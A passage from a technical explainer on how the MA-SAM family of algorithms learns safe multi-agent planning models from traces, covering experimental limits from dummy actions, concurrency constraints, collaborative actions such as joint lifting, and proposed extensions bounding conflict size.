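In Logistics, a third of the preconditions MA-SAM learned were unnecessary, yet the model permitted 99% of the correct steps. This is possible because an unnecessary precondition doesn't block an action if it is true whenever the agent needs that action.

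Many of these preconditions are always true in practice. In Blocks, for example, an agent can pick up a block only if its hand is empty, so it is never holding that block. MA-SAM learns "not holding the block" as a separate precondition because no trace can contradict it. The extra condition lowers precision but never rules out a possible step.

Other unnecessary preconditions reflect only what the traces happened to contain, like the requirement in the first section that the robot be outside the room when it uses the key. These lower precision too, and they can prevent valid plans. Unlike precision, the applicability rate distinguishes between the two kinds, but only for states that occur in ordinary solutions to the test problems. If a problem needs an unusual solution, the model may be stricter than a rate of 0.99 suggests.

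### How much the dummy actions limit the results

The dummy actions put SAM at a severe disadvantage. In Blocks, SAM could use only about seven steps out of 70, compared with about 63 in the merged traces without dummy actions. In Mordoch and colleagues' 2022 experiments with purely sequential traces, SAM solved every Blocks test problem after about 38 transitions. Its failure to solve any in 2026 therefore shows how much it hurts performance to discard 90% of the data, but the experimenters had created most of the discarded steps.

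SAM could also never learn the dummy actions. The experimenters added them only to steps that contained a real action, so a dummy action never occurred alone. If a test problem started with dummy-predicate false and required it to be true, SAM could not solve it, however much data it had. The paper does not state how many goals included dummy-predicate.

The test is harder in one way for MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ than a natural one, because every action in a step could have caused a change in dummy-predicate. It is also easier in one way, because the dummy actions occur at random, so each real action will eventually occur without one, showing that the real action does not affect dummy-predicate. The experiments therefore create temporary ambiguity, which more data removes. They do not test the case MA-SAM+ was developed for, in which two actions always occur together and the ambiguity is permanent.

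The Rovers experiment with teams of 2 to 16 agents was the only one without dummy actions. In it, MA-SAM+ showed no notable advantage over MA-SAM, and both outperformed SAM mostly with four agents. With two agents, SAM could use nearly all the steps, so the other two algorithms could improve on it only slightly. No algorithm solved any problem with 16 agents.

Each recorded step in the eight main datasets also contained at most two real actions, although some problems had up to 12 agents. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson noted in 2019 that relatively few multi-agent planners could reliably handle simultaneous actions, which makes suitable traces hard to generate. Recordings of a real team with fixed routines, such as warehouse robots that always lift and steer together, would test more directly whether the benefits of macro-actions outweigh their drawbacks.

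## Actions that block or need one another

MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ assume that simultaneous actions do not interfere and that their effects add up. The first assumption fails when two robots try to pass through a narrow doorway together, and the second fails when two robots together lift a table too heavy for either of them. Mordoch and colleagues suggest several extensions to their algorithms for such cases but have not tested them. Each extension limits how actions can interact, because without such limits a safe learner can use only the combinations of actions it has already seen.

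### How planners describe interactions

*Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 2001) gives each action a list of other actions that must or must not happen at the same time. These requirements are called concurrency constraints. For example, an agent can pick up a block only if no other agent is picking it up at the same time.

An action's effects can also depend on what other agents are doing. In Boutilier and Brafman's main example, two agents move a large set of blocks to another room by putting them on a table and carrying it. The blocks stay on the table if both agents lift at once, but they all fall off if only one agent lifts. At the destination, one agent can lower its side alone to unload all the blocks at once.

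Crosby and colleagues express concurrency constraints as limits on how many agents may use an object in the same step. Their maze domain has three kinds of connection between neighbouring places:

| Connection | Fewest agents at once | Most agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| door | 1 | 1 |
| bridge, which collapses after the first crossing | 1 | all |
| boat | 2 | all |

Limits of this kind restrict which actions can happen together, but the effects of a permitted joint action are still the union of the individual effects. Shekhar and Brafman (2018), in *Representing and Planning with Interacting Actions and Privacy*, define a collaborative action as a minimal combination of individual actions whose effect differs from that union. For example, a heavy box moves only if two agents push it together, so the model needs a separate action, 2push, for the joint push.

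### How MA-SAM could learn an unsafe model

Suppose two robots always lift a table together, one on each side, and the dishes on it stay in place. The action is lift(?robot, ?side), and the fluents are raised(?side) and dishes-on-table. From one such step, MA-SAM draws two conclusions:

- Each robot's action raises its own side, because the other robot's action does not involve that side.
- Lifting does not remove the dishes, because they are still on the table afterwards (Rule 2).

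The learned model therefore allows one robot to lift one side alone and predicts that the dishes will stay on the table, when in fact they slide off. More traces of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

If another trace showed a robot lifting one side alone, MA-SAM would derive both that lifting removes the dishes and that it does not. This contradiction would show that the effects of simultaneous actions are not simply their individual effects combined, but MA-SAM has no rule for resolving it.

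### Without limits, a learner can only repeat combinations

A safe learner can never allow a joint action that does not appear in the traces. The traces fit both a model in which the joint action's effects are the union of the individual effects and a model in which the actions block each other in every state, and either model could be the real one. The same argument applies to an agent acting alone if the traces show it acting only with others.

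The learner must therefore treat each joint action as a separate action, as SAMoJA does. Mordoch and colleagues call this "the only safe solution" when nothing is known about the interactions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Partial Observability and Interacting Actions* (Shekhar, 2021) describes two extremes. If effects add up, a model needs to describe only the individual actions, which number 50 for a team of ten agents with five actions each. If the interactions are completely irregular, the model has to describe every joint action, and the same team has roughly 60 million of them.

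SAMoJA can still apply a joint action in new states, and a lifted version could also apply it to new objects. The lifted version would have to record which actions share an object. Observing two robots pass through different doors does not show that both can use the same door at once, so the two cases must count as different joint actions.

### Conflicts among at most n actions

The first proposal concerns actions that can block one another but whose effects still add up. MA-SAM can learn the effects as before, but it must also learn which actions can happen together. Mordoch and colleagues suggest assuming that every conflict involves at most n actions. The learner can then infer that a larger joint action is free of conflicts if every group of n of its actions appears together in the traces.

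For n = 2 and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, belonging to different agents, the learner needs three observations:

1. a₁ and a₂ together
2. a₁ and a₃ together
3. a₂ and a₃ together

It can then allow all three at once, although no trace shows that combination. This is safe because, by assumption, one or two of the actions would be enough to cause any conflict among the three, and those actions appear in at least one of the observed pairs, which the agents carried out successfully. The same argument works for any n and any larger group.

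For ten agents with five actions each, the number of groups to observe depends on n as follows:

| Largest possible conflict (n) | Groups of exactly n actions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 131,250 |
| 5 | 787,500 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

The first figure comes from 45 pairs of agents with 25 combinations of actions each. The last is the number of full joint actions, in which all ten agents act. With n = 2, the number of groups the learner needs to see is therefore about 1/8,700 of the number of full joint actions.

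The learner may need far fewer steps than there are groups of actions. If actions can block but never need one another, a successful step with ten active agents shows that all 45 pairs of actions in it are compatible. If each agent chose one of its five actions at random in every step, and no actions conflicted, 250 steps would include all 1,125 pairs with a probability of more than 95%. Real teams follow plans, so some pairs may never appear. The learner then forbids every joint action that contains a missing pair but can still use the others.

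This inference is safe only if n is large enough. Suppose a bridge can carry two robots but collapses under three. Every pair of robots can cross, so a learner that assumes n = 2 would allow three to cross together. The smallest conflict here involves three actions, so n must be at least 3. The learner cannot work this out from the traces, because they contain only joint actions that worked. Someone who knows the domain has to supply n.

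Conflicts may also depend on the state. For example, two robots might be able to pass each other in a corridor only when the floor is dry. The learner could handle this by applying SAM's Rule 1 to each group of n actions, keeping as preconditions all literals that were true every time those actions were taken together. A larger joint action would then require the preconditions of every such group it contains.

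Limiting the size of conflicts does not remove the exponential lower bound on the number of traces, which holds even when actions never conflict.

### Learning how many agents can share an object

The second proposal limits how many actions in a joint action can involve the same object, using limits like those of Crosby and colleagues. The learner counts such actions in each joint action in the traces and allows only numbers between the smallest and largest counts.

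Suppose the traces show two robots crossing a bridge together in one step and four in another. The learner then allows any two, three or four robots to cross together. If the real limits are one and five, the learned range lies inside the real one, so the model is safe but too strict. Like SAM's preconditions, the range can only become more permissive as traces are added. With ten robots, these two steps are enough to allow 375 different groups to cross.

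This saving depends on three further assumptions:

- **No gaps.** If a boat needs an even number of rowers, trips with two and four do not show that three can row it.
- **Similar objects.** A learner can transfer limits from one bridge to another only if both have the same limits.
- **The right things to count.** Crosby and colleagues mention a doorway that several agents can paint at once but only one can pass through. If the learner counted both actions together, three painters would lead it to send three agents through at once.

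The designer also has to decide which combination of objects each limit applies to. In the maze, the limit for a boat applies to the boat and its starting place as a pair. Otherwise, two agents on opposite banks could satisfy the minimum of two by rowing the same boat in opposite directions.

### Searching the learned model for contradictions

Mordoch and colleagues also propose checking whether two learned actions have contradictory preconditions or effects when they involve the same objects. A planner could then exclude such pairs from its search.

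This check can find some conflicts but cannot prove that there are none. In an example from Shekhar and Brafman, two agents sail the same boat to different ports. The effects clash without formally contradicting each other, as with the two trucks that load the same package. Shekhar and Brafman therefore require the user to state which effects are incompatible.

MA-SAM assumes that no action removes a precondition of another simultaneous action. This excludes the boat example, but it also excludes two agents pushing a box together, because each push requires the box to be in its old position and moves it away from there.

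### Collaborative effects as conditional effects

Collaborative actions are easiest to learn when they are labeled in the traces. If a trace records joint-lift(robot-1, robot-2, table) as one action, MA-SAM+ can already represent it as a macro-action whose parameters include the robots.

If the trace records only two separate lifts, Mordoch and colleagues suggest treating the joint result as a conditional effect that occurs when the actions involve the same object. Two pushes would then move a heavy box if both agents push the same box, but not if they push different ones. The proposal again requires a limit n, this time on how many actions can combine in a collaborative effect. MA-SAM+ would learn all joint actions of up to n actions, using the earlier extension of SAM to conditional effects.

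With n = 2, ten agents with five actions each have 1,175 such joint actions (50 single actions and 1,125 pairs). If the traces contained only these joint actions, each with ordinary preconditions and effects, SAM's bound would be about 258,000 traces for ten fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For all 60 million joint actions, it would be about 13 billion traces. Conditional effects would increase both numbers.

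A limit on n is not enough to predict the effects of larger groups, however. Suppose a third robot can sweep the floor while the other two lift the table. The traces show every single action and every pair:

| Joint action | Dishes afterwards |
|---|---|
| lift left | on the floor |
| lift right | on the floor |
| sweep | on the table |
| lift left, sweep | on the floor |
| lift right, sweep | on the floor |
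| lift left, lift right | on the table |

At least two models fit these observations. In the first, the dishes fall only when one side goes up without the other. In the second, they also fall whenever one robot sweeps while another lifts the left side, because the sweeping robot bumps into it. Every interaction in both models involves at most two actions, but the models predict different outcomes when all three robots act. A safe learner therefore cannot rely on the dishes staying on the table.

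The inference works for conflicts because adding an agent never removes a conflict. Adding an agent can remove a collaborative effect, however, as when a second robot lifts the other side of the table. A step with ten active agents therefore does not show what each of the 45 pairs would do alone.

Shekhar and Brafman's language has a rule that would settle the example. The language describes a joint action as a set of individual and collaborative actions, and it requires individual actions to be merged into a collaborative one wherever possible. The pair "lift left, sweep" needs no collaborative action, because its result is the union of the two individual results. The three robots therefore perform a joint lift and a sweep, and the dishes stay on the table. A learner could adopt this rule, but the safety of its plans would then depend on the rule being true in the real domain.

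Even this rule leaves some cases open. In Shekhar and Brafman's box-pushing domain, an agent that pushes a box alone hurts its back, while two agents that push together do not. If three agents push the same box, any two could count as the pair, and the agent the model predicts will be hurt depends on which pair is chosen. Shekhar and Brafman leave it to the modeller to add a 3push action or limit each box to two agents. A safe learner would have to observe all three pushing together or forbid the combination.

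### From proposals to usable planners

Mordoch and colleagues did not include conflicting or collaborative actions in their experiments and left both to future work. No test of their proposals appears to have been published by December 2026. OHCAM, which Jewett and colleagues presented in August 2026, can learn conditional effects on nearby objects, including effects on every object of a certain kind, similar to the rule that everything on a tilted table falls off. But OHCAM learns by experimenting, which a safe learner cannot do.

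Some planners could already use the resulting models. Crosby and colleagues translate problems with limits on shared objects into single-agent problems. With k agents, the translated problem has 2k times as many actions as the agents have in total, so ten agents with five actions each give 1,000 actions. With this translation, an ordinary planner solved mazes with up to 20 agents. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson built the first planner for effects that depend on what other agents are doing.

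Collaborative actions can make planning much slower. Shekhar and Brafman tested their own translation on a domain in which agents carry tables with fragile objects between rooms. The planner solved the smallest problem, with three agents, in one second. The hardest, with five agents and only 15 objects in total, took about 46 minutes.
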